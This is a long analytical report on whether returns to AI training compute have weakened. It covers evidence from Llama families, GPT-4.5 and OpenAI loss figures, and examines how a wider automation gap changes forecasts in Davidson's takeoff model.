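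He gives more weight to the language models, but the higher figures raise his guess above 1. At the extremes of this evidence, 4.8 standard deviations could take from less than 1 OOM to 6 OOMs.

The Redwood Research estimate also concerns a later period than most of the gap. Greenblatt asked what further progress would bring after AI had automated AI research, and he expects returns to move closer to the brain figures as AI improves. Returns between 20% and 100% automation could therefore be lower than 1.2. In his model, each OOM also provides three times as many copies running 1.25 times as fast, so the rise in ability is only part of the benefit.

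Davidson's argument from human IQ assumes that AI gains as much from size as brains seem to. He thought that an AI might cross the gap by going from an IQ of 45 to one of 155, and calculated from brain sizes that this would take 2 OOMs. Greenblatt's evidence from language models suggests that AI gains much less from size. At his figure of 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, the same 110 points, or 7.3 standard deviations, would take about 6 OOMs.

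### Returns that weaken partway

The calculation so far applies the fall in returns evenly across the whole gap. If returns instead hold for a while and then drop, one can divide the gap into stretches, calculate each separately and add the results.

Suppose returns stay at their old level for the first 2 OOMs, which cover half the distance, and then halve. The second half then takes 4 OOMs instead of 2, so the gap is 2 + 4 = 6 OOMs. The gap would be the same if returns fell to two thirds of their old level over the whole distance. Averaging the returns over the two halves of the distance would give three quarters of the old level and a gap of only 5.3 OOMs, which is too low because the harder half takes 4 of the 6 OOMs.

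If returns fall evenly across the gap, the first large training run after 20% AI would already disappoint. If they fall late, developers could increase compute a hundredfold without seeing any weakness, and would learn that the gap was 6 OOMs only when half of it remained. Healthy returns today therefore don't rule out a wide gap.

A gradual decline in returns can have a larger effect. Whitfill and colleagues noticed that the growth of time horizon levelled off slightly among their largest models, so they tried a formula in which returns shrink as compute grows. It fitted a little better than constant returns, accounting for 97% of the variation within their comparisons rather than 95%, which they treated as weak evidence. If OpenAI's compute grows more slowly after about 2028, as the company's own projections imply, this formula increases the forecast delay in reaching a one-week horizon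 from two years to seven.

A simpler calculation shows why the forecast is so sensitive. Suppose the first OOM delivers the old returns and each later one delivers 10% less than the one before. A distance that used to take 4 OOMs then takes about 4.9. If each delivers 20% less, it takes about 7.2. If each delivers 25% less, no finite number of OOMs is enough, because the total gains approach the full distance without reaching it. In the formula that Whitfill and colleagues fitted, the horizon also approaches a ceiling when algorithms are held fixed. Their data are too limited to show whether such a ceiling exists or where it would be.

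### Why logarithmic returns are already in the estimate

Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) that progress in AI has been impressive over time but very poor for the resources used. By his count, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much training compute as the model before. When OpenAI released o1, it plotted the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest against compute on a logarithmic scale, and the points lay close to a straight line. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the compute by the same factor. Using Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 for the relationship between loss and compute, he also points out that halving the loss requires doubling compute 20 times, a roughly millionfold increase.

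In most fields, having to multiply the inputs to get each further gain of the same size would be a sign of failure. According to Ord, the laboratories were enthusiastic anyway because they had room to spend thousands of times more and the possible rewards were large enough to justify it.

Davidson measured his gap in OOMs, so these facts are no reason to widen it. His argument from GPT-2 and GPT-3 already assumes that each further improvement requires about 300 times as much effective compute, which is a logarithmic return. A forecaster who raises the gap from 4 OOMs to 6 after reading Ord's essay has counted the same fact twice. A reason to revise the gap would be evidence that each improvement now requires more than 5,000 times as much effective compute, as it would if returns were two thirds of their former level.

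A one-line entry on Gwern Branwen's website, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, likewise says that "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than the known power laws predict. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that performance would have to flatten eventually, although they saw no sign of it in their data.

The choice of scale can still make returns seem to fall when the scaling law has held exactly. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, each tenfold increase in compute removes 11% of the remaining loss. Measured in points of loss, the gain from one more OOM is 37% smaller after 4 OOMs than at the start, so returns seem to have fallen below two thirds of their former level. To find a real fall, one has to compare the new result with what the old curve predicted at that amount of compute.

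### Why a straight line in loss may not be a straight line in tasks

Developers can predict loss well across increases in compute as large as Davidson's gap. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that OpenAI fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and that the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase. If the share of tasks that AI can perform depended on loss in some simple way, forecasters could estimate the gap from such a curve.

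One obstacle is that a job usually succeeds or fails as a whole. If a job has 100 steps that must all be right, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job about once in 40,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Steady tenfold drops in the error rate per step therefore take the AI from almost never finishing the job to usually finishing it. Zhao and Ren note that scoring of this kind can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly when the underlying improvement is smooth. For the gap, this means that modestly weaker returns, as measured by loss, could delay the automation of a large block of tasks, or hardly any, depending on how reliable the AI already is at each step.

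Loss is also an average over text, whereas Davidson weights tasks by wages. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) explains smooth scaling as the sum of many separate skills, each of which a model has either learned or not. Models learn common skills first, and each rarer skill reduces the average loss by less. On this account, the remaining loss falls as a power of the number of skills learned. If that power were 0.3, halving the loss would take about ten times as many skills. A skill that rarely appears in text, and so barely affects the loss, may still be essential to a well-paid job. Automating the last tasks in the economy could therefore depend on improvements too small to notice on a loss curve.

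Ord writes, however, that the real-world effects may scale much better even if measures of quality improve slowly. A slight gain in reliability, for example, may let firms use an AI without checking every answer. Returns to compute would then fall less when measured in tasks than when measured in loss.

The floor can also differ between kinds of text. Kaplan and colleagues found that their models' loss was higher on books and Wikipedia than on text like their training data, but the gap stayed roughly constant as both losses fell. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) gives each pairing of training data and test data its own floor, the lowest loss that a model trained on one could reach on the other. If some of the tasks needed for full automation require a loss below the floor for the relevant kind of text, extra compute will not make AI capable of them, even while the loss on ordinary text keeps falling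 as predicted.

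## Checking whether returns to compute have weakened

A forecaster who widens the gap from 4 OOMs to 6 is claiming that each tenfold increase in training compute now adds only two thirds of the capability it used to. A clean test of that claim would measure the capability gained per OOM across models that share algorithms and data but differ in compute, then repeat the measurement on newer or much larger models. Dividing the second result by the first gives the r in the conversion formula.

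Comparing successive flagship models is a poor way to measure returns to compute, because companies usually change their algorithms and data at the same time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effect of those other changes by training small models on combinations of public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the better datasets were equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute and the better designs to a 3.7-fold increase. If the two multiply, a 2025 model had an advantage equivalent to about 1.6 OOMs of compute over a 2019 model trained with the same compute. The factors may differ for much larger models, but attributing such an advantage to compute would badly overstate returns.

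A trend over calendar time has the same problem. The capability gained in a year is the gain per OOM multiplied by the OOMs of effective compute added that year, and effective compute includes gains from better algorithms. A steady trend could therefore mean steady returns, or falling returns offset by faster progress in algorithms.

### Inferring returns from a steady trend

Whitfill and colleagues, whose estimate of 2.8 times the time horizon per OOM appeared earlier, try to get around this problem with theory. They write

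time horizon = F(A × C),

where C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and F can be any smooth function. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute. In the standard economic model of research that they adopt, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Here λ is how strongly research output responds to experimental compute, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at a rate g, then

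growth rate of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × g,

where e is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in training compute with algorithms held fixed. In other words, e measures returns to compute.

From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. If both growth rates are constant, e must be constant too. By this argument, returns had not weakened by 2025, and halving compute's growth rate would halve the time horizon's growth rate.

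The conclusion depends on algorithmic progress keeping in step with compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, using their measured value of 0.454 for e. If e were two thirds as large and training compute grew at the same rate, algorithms would have had to improve about 13-fold a year (calculated for this report) to produce the same seven-month doubling. Whitfill and colleagues' 95% interval for algorithmic progress runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the trend alone can't rule out the weaker returns.

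The trend may not have been steady either. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, point to signs that METR's doubling time shortened from seven months to four in 2024. Unless compute growth also sped up, the formula implies that either returns rose or algorithms improved faster. Faster algorithmic improvement is more likely, because in 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering.

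Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute is the only limit on AI research. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This correction is small, but it doesn't cover the case in which most of the researchers are AI systems.

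### Comparing models within a family

The comparisons within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, described earlier, provide a more direct test. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to 30 data points covering about 4 orders of magnitude of training compute, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those levels. Constant returns therefore describe the data fairly well, although the largest models fall somewhat below the line.

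The shortfall at the top could arise because Meta trained the versions of Llama with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on the same text, whereas frontier developers have probably increased data roughly in step with model size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate each model's expected loss, and then the smallest amount of compute that could have reached that loss with the best balance of size and data. With this adjusted compute, R² rose to 0.949 and the line became straighter. However, if the formula misjudges how much compute the unbalanced models wasted, the correction could hide a real decline in returns or create a false one.

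Some levelling remained after the correction, so they also tried the formula with falling returns described earlier. They consider the forecasts that assume constant returns a lower bound on the delay if returns are falling.

The main forecasts by Whitfill and colleagues hold returns to compute constant, so the delays they predict are not evidence of weaker returns and do not change the width of the gap. Using OpenAI's projections of slower compute growth, they predict that AI will reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. They predict 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend suggests. Longer tasks and higher reliability are delayed more because more of the progress they need falls in the period of slow growth.

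### Three generations of Llama

Ho and colleagues come closest to a before-and-after comparison. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to put the models on one capability scale. They then measured how much capability rose with the logarithm of training compute within each of three generations of Llama. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method but rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

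The published slopes are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 per natural-log unit of compute. The table converts them to gains per OOM. The index points are approximate because Epoch has since revised the index. The last column uses the relationship that Ho and colleagues fitted between capability and time horizon.

| Model family | Capability units per OOM | Index points per OOM | Time horizon multiplied per OOM by |
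|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | about 10 | 4.6 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 | about 11 | 5.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.28 | about 7 | 2.8 |

The slope for Llama 3.1 is 63% of the average for the two earlier generations. Taken at face value, this would widen a gap of 4 OOMs to 6.3 OOMs, slightly more than in the running example. This lower slope is the most direct published sign that returns have fallen. It agrees with the figure of 2.8 from Whitfill and colleagues, but they also used Llama 3.1, so the two results are not fully independent.

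However, Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 slope. A lower slope means attributing more of the observed progress to better algorithms, and this one implies that algorithms became about 20 times as efficient each year, far above most other estimates. They could not find a reason for the difference. Each slope was also estimated from only four models. A forecaster could reasonably lower r a little based on this evidence, but the evidence is too weak to establish a value of two thirds.

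### GPT-4.5 and the argument over pretraining

Most of the public argument has concerned pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, using about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. The blogger tmychow recalls in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that people noticed at the launch that GPT-4.5 improved little on the smaller GPT-4o and did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much. Within two months OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5.

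The forum post *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* lists GPT-4.5 among the signs that pretraining has reached diminishing returns. It also cites Grok 3, which disappointed too, even though xAI reportedly used another order of magnitude of compute. The post argues that people who expected advanced AI soon because of pretraining should now expect it later, just as they moved their forecasts earlier when scaling was going well.

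GPT-5 seemed to confirm that returns to compute had weakened. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had focused on post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason.

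A company can have good reason to favor post-training over pretraining even if returns to pretraining haven't changed. In Epoch's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. New reasoning methods made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining, for an extra $4 million rather than an extra $400 million. OpenAI's choice therefore shows that post-training gave more improvement per dollar in 2025, but it is weak evidence about whether a tenfold increase in pretraining compute had become less useful than it was in 2020.

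Chips were also scarce. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to stay on the old trend. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told the news site Transformer in its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of that size would take at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, but it needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. He didn't expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

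Whether GPT-4.5 fell short depends on what it is compared with. Tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that GPT-4.5 scored on or above that trend. Tmychow reports very similar results after allowing for a fourfold improvement in algorithmic efficiency each year.

The same allowance matters much more on Epoch's index. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 at 126.2 and GPT-4.5 at 137.6, a gain of 11.4 points. At the average Llama rate of about 9 points per OOM, a tenfold increase in compute should have added 9, so GPT-4.5 did slightly better than expected. But the two releases were almost two years apart. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year in that time, effective compute grew by about 2.1 OOMs and the expected gain was 19 points. The actual gain was only 60% of that. (These comparisons are calculated here.)

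The 60% figure probably understates returns, because the estimate of 3.5-fold progress includes better post-training, and GPT-4.5 was released without reasoning training. Epoch's 90% intervals are also wide, at roughly 121 to 130 for GPT-4 and 135 to 139 for GPT-4.5, so comparing the two models is compatible with returns staying at their old level or falling to two thirds of it.

A reply to *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* explains why GPT-4.5 looked worse to users than these figures suggest. People compared it with recent models, some of which had plausibly used about a third as much training compute. Tripling compute is only half an OOM, so at the same rate of 9 points per OOM, it should add about 4.5 index points if returns are unchanged and 3 if they have fallen to two thirds of their old level. No user could reliably notice that difference of 1.5 points, which is smaller than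 the uncertainty in GPT-4.5's score. The reply estimates that systems planned for 2028 to 2030 could use 120 to 250 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, which would make a far better test.

Grok 4 is some evidence that returns to compute have weakened. *Transformer* reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not clearly better than smaller rivals. Some observers blame weaker algorithms at xAI, which is plausible, but we can't tell whether algorithms or returns were the problem without a smaller Grok trained in the same way.

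Controlled experiments give more support to the view that scaling still works. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks followed a simple power law in the training budget when the ratio of training data to model size was fixed. This is evidence that task scores can improve predictably when compute is the main thing that changes. It doesn't show whether the same law holds for the much larger runs that full automation would require.

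### What OpenAI's loss figures add

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining results of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The results show each model's log-perplexity (prediction loss) on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast.

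In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5. This pattern is better evidence that OpenAI had stopped scaling pretraining than that scaling had stopped working. During most of that time OpenAI was not making its base models much larger. Epoch estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Loss improved clearly in GPT-4.5, the one model for which OpenAI did increase pretraining compute by a large factor.

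The steep fall in 2026 is harder to interpret. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining is still improving, and they are strong evidence against the claim that it had stopped. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. The drop from GPT-4 to that model is nearly twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

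Calculating returns requires dividing each drop in loss by the OOMs of compute behind it, but OpenAI plots its figures against dates. *Free Press Journal* reports that the company attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and partly to automation of its research. If better algorithms produced most of the improvement, returns to compute could have fallen even as the loss curve became steeper.

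The measurements have limits. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units a model predicts, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the scores for this. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists further weaknesses that Pachocki himself names, including that the floor is unknown and that the measure misses progress outside pretraining. The earlier calculation showed that a small error in the floor can change the estimated gap by as much as the fall in returns one is trying to detect.

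### Why a rising capabilities index leaves the question open

Epoch AI calculates from September 2026 data that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 on the index by mid-September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

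These numbers make it very hard to argue that AI progress has slowed in general, but we can't use them to calculate the gain from each tenfold increase in training compute. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, the score rose by 12.4 points because of better post-training, while training compute probably fell. Dividing the points gained by the change in orders of magnitude of compute would give a negative return, which makes no sense as a property of scaling.

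The yearly rate is ambiguous in the same way. At 9 index points per OOM, a rise of 14 points a year requires effective compute to grow by about 1.6 OOMs a year. If returns fell to 6 points per OOM, the same rise would require 2.3 OOMs a year. To tell these two cases apart, a forecaster needs to know how much compute went into each model and how much algorithms and data improved.

There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for 2026's closed frontier models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total compute spending is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. That spending covers experiments and serving customers as well as training, so it can't replace a training compute figure for each model. The 7 to 11 points per order of magnitude from the Llama families remain the nearest published guide, but they come from models that score well below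 today's best.

The evidence up to late 2026 is therefore consistent with a modest fall in returns but doesn't show that one has happened. Someone revising Davidson's estimate could keep r at 1 as the central case and give real weight to values around 0.6 or 0.7, which would widen a gap of 4 OOMs to about 6 or 7. A value near zero is much harder to justify, since the Llama comparisons and GPT-4.5's loss both show that additional compute still helps.

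### Results that resemble flatter scaling

Several common results look like weaker returns even when the gain per OOM is unchanged. Before lowering r, a forecaster should check for each of them:

- The benchmark may be close to its maximum score. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes how benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, while an underlying index of capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. On a typical S-curve, equal steps in capability might raise a score from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The last step adds 3 points and the first adds 23, although the model improved equally each time. Harder tests or a combined index avoid the problem.
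- The developer may have enlarged the model without adding data. Suppose half of a model's excess loss comes from its size and half from limited data, and making it ten times larger halves the first part. The first tenfold enlargement removes 25% of the excess, the next 17% and the one after that 10%. Llama 3.1 shows a similar pattern on Epoch's index, gaining about 11 points per OOM between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions and about 5 between the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. Fixed data could explain some of that drop, and the wide intervals around the scores could explain more.
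- Compute may be growing more slowly, which slows yearly progress without changing returns. Dividing the gain by the OOMs added, instead of by the years elapsed, removes the effect, provided that algorithms improve at the same rate relative to compute.
- The larger model may have competed against smaller models with newer methods. Tmychow estimates that GPT-4o and its contemporaries were 4 to 8 times smaller than GPT-4 and performed as well or better. A large model that barely beats such rivals may still be far better than a small model trained in its own way, and only the second comparison measures returns to compute.

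## Choosing what stays fixed: the start, the end or today's systems

A forecaster who widens the gap from 4 OOMs to 6 has to decide which end moves. If full automation takes a hundred times as much effective compute as expected, it would arrive later. If 20% AI instead takes a hundredth as much as expected, it would arrive sooner, and full automation probably would too.

Suppose that, compared with today's largest training run, training 20% AI would take 2 OOMs more effective compute and training 100% AI would take 6 OOMs more. If returns to compute fall to two thirds of their former level from now on, both distances grow by half, to 3 OOMs for 20% AI and 9 OOMs for 100% AI. The gap between them therefore grows from 4 OOMs to 6. The table compares this with two other ways to reach a gap of 6 OOMs.

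| What the forecaster holds fixed | OOMs from today to 20% AI | OOMs from today to 100% AI | Gap in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (original estimate) | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Today's systems, with weaker returns from here on | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| The compute needed for 20% AI | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| The compute needed for 100% AI | 0 | 6 | 6 |

In the last row, today's systems can readily perform a fifth of all cognitive tasks. Weaker returns cannot explain that, because a milestone doesn't come closer when each tenfold increase in compute adds less capability. The last row would make sense if we discovered something else, for example that AI can already do far more paid work than anyone had thought but is no closer to doing all of it.

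Holding 20% AI fixed makes sense if returns will weaken only after that point, or if new evidence applies only to the harder tasks. For example, a forecaster might believe that language models are enough for the first fifth of tasks, then learn that the rest need very large amounts of reinforcement learning. If returns fall evenly, today's systems are the right fixed point, because the compute developers have already used doesn't change.

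### Why a wider gap can bring full automation sooner

The Full Takeoff Model has separate inputs for the full-automation requirement and the gap, so changing only the gap keeps the end fixed and moves the start. Davidson found that widening the gap this way makes full automation arrive sooner.

With the full-automation requirement fixed at 10^36 FLOP, widening the gap from 4 OOMs to 6 lowers the requirement for 20% AI from 10^32 to 10^30. Davidson expects a surge in investment to begin once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, and the wider gap also lowers that requirement, from 10^30.7 effective FLOP to about 10^28 (calculated here from the model's code).

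AI also begins to help with research earlier. Davidson estimates that automating 20% of research tasks multiplies research output by about 1.2 to 2, and automating half of them multiplies it by 2 to 8. Developers therefore make more of the progress toward 10^36 FLOP with large budgets and help from AI. They reach full automation sooner, even though the period between 20% and 100% is longer. Davidson concludes that the world would probably avoid full automation until 2060 only if the compute requirement were large and the gap were narrow.

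This result can mislead anyone using the model to study flatter scaling. Weaker returns should delay full automation, but entering a gap of 6 OOMs and changing nothing else makes it arrive earlier. If today's largest run stood at 10^30 effective FLOP, weaker returns would move the requirement for 20% AI from 10^32 to 10^33 and the requirement for 100% AI from 10^36 to 10^39. The user would need to raise the full-automation requirement by 3 OOMs as well as widening the gap from 4 OOMs to 6.

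Davidson gives results for both pairs of inputs. With a requirement of about 10^36 FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, the model's date for full automation is 2044. With about 10^39 FLOP and a gap of 6 OOMs, it is 2050. Weaker returns therefore delay full automation by six years in this model. The same thousandfold increase in the requirement delays it by 12 years in Cotra's earlier model, which leaves out AI's help with research. The dates rest on inputs from 2023 and are less useful than the comparison.

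Davidson's general lesson from the model is that, for a given full-automation requirement, a slower takeoff means full automation comes sooner. A critic who examined the model's code objects that this holds only if whatever widens the gap changes nothing else. If the gap is wide because firms find it hard to divide jobs between people and AI, research laboratories would have the same trouble, and the tasks left to people would hold up research more. Firms might also buy only AI that is cheap to run, which would rule out making up for a smaller training run by letting the AI think for longer.

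The critic widened the gap from 4 OOMs to 7, made unautomated tasks a tighter bottleneck in research, and removed the option of trading training compute for thinking time, all at once. Full automation then came later, although its compute requirement had not changed. Under Davidson's formula, automating half of all research tasks can multiply research output by at most 8, even with unlimited AI labour. The critic's tighter bottleneck lowers that limit to about 3.5 (calculated here).

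The counterexample needs three changes at once, so it doesn't refute Davidson's mechanism. But it shows that to predict the date of full automation, a forecaster needs to know why the gap is wider, as well as its width and the full-automation requirement.

### How the model fills in the other milestones

The model needs a compute requirement for every level of automation, but users enter only the full-automation requirement and the gap. The code calculates the rest with a fixed rule. It takes the seventh root of the gap, called the unit, which is about 3.7 for a gap of 10,000. It then divides the full-automation requirement by powers of the unit and connects the resulting points with straight lines on a logarithmic scale.

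| Share of tasks automated | Rule | Requirement of 10^36, gap of 4 OOMs | Requirement of 10^39, gap of 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | full requirement | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | divided by unit^4 | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | divided by unit^7 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | divided by unit^8.5 | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | divided by unit^9.5 | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 0% | divided by unit^10.5 | 10^30 | 10^28.5 |

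The critic tested the model with the inputs in the last column, which represent the case where only the harder tasks need much more reinforcement learning. The requirement for 20% AI stays at 10^32 FLOP, so the easier tasks should be unaffected. Yet in the model, AI reached 6% automation and investment surged about two and a half years sooner.

The rule causes this because it sets the 5% requirement equal to the 20% requirement divided by unit^2.5. Raising the gap from 4 OOMs to 7 raises the unit from 3.7 to 10, which increases the compute needed for the hardest tasks but cuts the compute needed for 5% automation to about a twelfth of what it was.

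The first tasks can take less compute to automate even when 20% and 100% AI both take more. If Kokotajlo's requirement for 100% AI rises from 3 × 10^29 to 10^33 FLOP, and the gap between 20% and 100% AI widens from 2 to 5 orders of magnitude, the requirement for 20% AI rises from 3 × 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. But the requirement for 5% AI falls from 10^26.8 to 10^26.2 FLOP.

The reverse happens when the gap narrows. Suppose a new technique could turn 20% AI into 100% AI with almost no extra compute. The rule would then put every level of automation, including the first 5%, at 10^32 FLOP. The surge in investment would come three years later, even though the technique makes no level of automation harder to reach.

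The critic proposed a rule in which changes at the top leave the lower levels alone:

- The requirements for 10%, 5% and 0% automation are fixed fractions of the requirement for 20%, namely 0.139, 0.037 and 0.01.
- The requirement for 50% is 0.00508 times the full requirement plus 0.99492 times the requirement for 20%.

The critic chose these numbers to reproduce the original curve at Davidson's best-guess inputs, so the two rules differ only when the gap changes. In the reinforcement learning test, the new rule doesn't move the early milestones, and takeoff takes 11 years instead of 8.6.

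Commenting on the critique before its publication, Davidson defended his rule by arguing that if tasks are bunched more closely above the 20% level, then other things being equal they should also be bunched more closely below it. Whether this is right depends on why the gap has changed. An even fall in returns to compute stretches the whole curve, and Davidson's rule represents that exactly. With a requirement of 10^39 FLOP and a gap of 6 OOMs, the 0% level stays at 10^30, and every other level is 1.5 times as many OOMs above it as before.

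The critic's rule is better for news that concerns only the harder tasks. But when the gap is wide, it always sets the requirement for 50% automation at about half a percent of the full requirement, so nearly all the extra width falls between 20% and 50%. In the reinforcement learning test, the 50% requirement rises from 10^33.7 FLOP to 10^36.7. Someone who thinks that only the last tenth of tasks is especially hard would need a different curve from either of these.

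In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson makes the stretch of his curve from about 1% to 20% automation half as wide as the stretch from 20% to 100%, although his best guess is that it should be at least as wide. He chose the narrower stretch so that users could enter a wide gap without contradicting the evidence about existing AI. If full automation took 10^30 FLOP and both stretches were 4 OOMs wide, 1% automation would have taken only 10^22 FLOP. Developers had already trained models with more than 100 times that much compute, and those models were not doing 1% of the world's cognitive work. When the critic changed the replacement rule to match Davidson's best guess, full automation came a little over two years earlier.

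Neither end of the gap is completely fixed. If the economy creates new tasks that AI can't do, AI that has mastered every task of 2020 still falls short of full automation. *Takeoff speeds report* suggests including the new tasks in the full-automation requirement and making the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck. The critic replies that the requirement then depends on how long takeoff lasts, since a longer takeoff gives the economy more time to create tasks. A forecaster would have to guess the length of takeoff, which the model is meant to predict, before choosing the model's inputs.

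Partial automation can also lower the requirement for full automation. When firms automate one step of a job, they often standardise the steps around it, which makes those steps easier to automate. Davidson thinks that including this effect would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. A very fast takeoff becomes less likely because AI would have to master the last tasks before firms had reorganised the work around them, and a very slow one because years of partial automation would have made those tasks easier.

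### How much of the gap AI has already crossed

If returns to compute weaken from now on, only the part of the gap that AI has yet to cross can widen. The table uses the model's curve with the original gap of 4 OOMs and applies returns of two thirds to the remaining part. All the figures are this report's own calculations.

| Share of tasks AI can readily perform today | OOMs already crossed | OOMs remaining, before and after | Whole gap after the revision |
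|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 0 | 4, then 6 | 6 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 3.4, then 5.1 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.3, then 3.4 | 5.1 |

Even at 50% automation, the revised gap would be more than 5 orders of magnitude. The starting position has a larger effect on the distance that remains, which a forecaster needs to know to predict when full automation will arrive.

Davidson used revenue to estimate where existing systems stood, counting 1% of tasks as roughly $0.5 trillion a year. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a companion post to his report, he equates $3 trillion a year with about 6% of tasks. The AI revenue estimates available to him ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, which would be 0.02% to 0.2% of tasks.

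Those estimates are too old to show where 2026 systems stand, but the conversion from revenue still works. Revenue of $400 billion a year, four times the top of Davidson's range, would correspond to only 0.8%. Unless AI revenue has reached the trillions, AI is still well short of 20% by this measure, and weaker returns to compute can still widen the whole gap.

However, revenue measures what customers pay, whereas the gap concerns what AI could do after a year of determined effort to adopt it. There are several reasons why revenue could be much too low:

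- Competition can push the price of an automated task far below the wages that people used to earn for it. Davidson notes that AI's effect on world output may exceed the size of its market.
- Firms usually take years to adopt a new technology. Regulators, cautious managers and workers who expect to lose their jobs can all slow it further.
- A laboratory may prefer to use its best systems for its own research instead of selling access to them.

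Because of these delays, Davidson gives a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first becomes able to disempower humanity. He expects AI to be able to perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks by then, and probably more than 85%. AI revenue could therefore correspond to less than 6% of tasks even after AI has crossed a large part of the gap.

Revenue can also overstate automation. Some customers pay for AI to do things that nobody was paid to do in 2020, such as summarising every email they receive. That revenue isn't evidence that AI can automate any of the work done in Davidson's base year.

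AI's share of research work gives a higher estimate. A forecaster who updated the model in early 2025 assumed that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. Part of the evidence was a set of research-engineering tests on which the best models did about as well as human experts given four hours. With more time, the experts improved much more than the models. The forecaster admitted that the 2.5% figure was hard to support with data.

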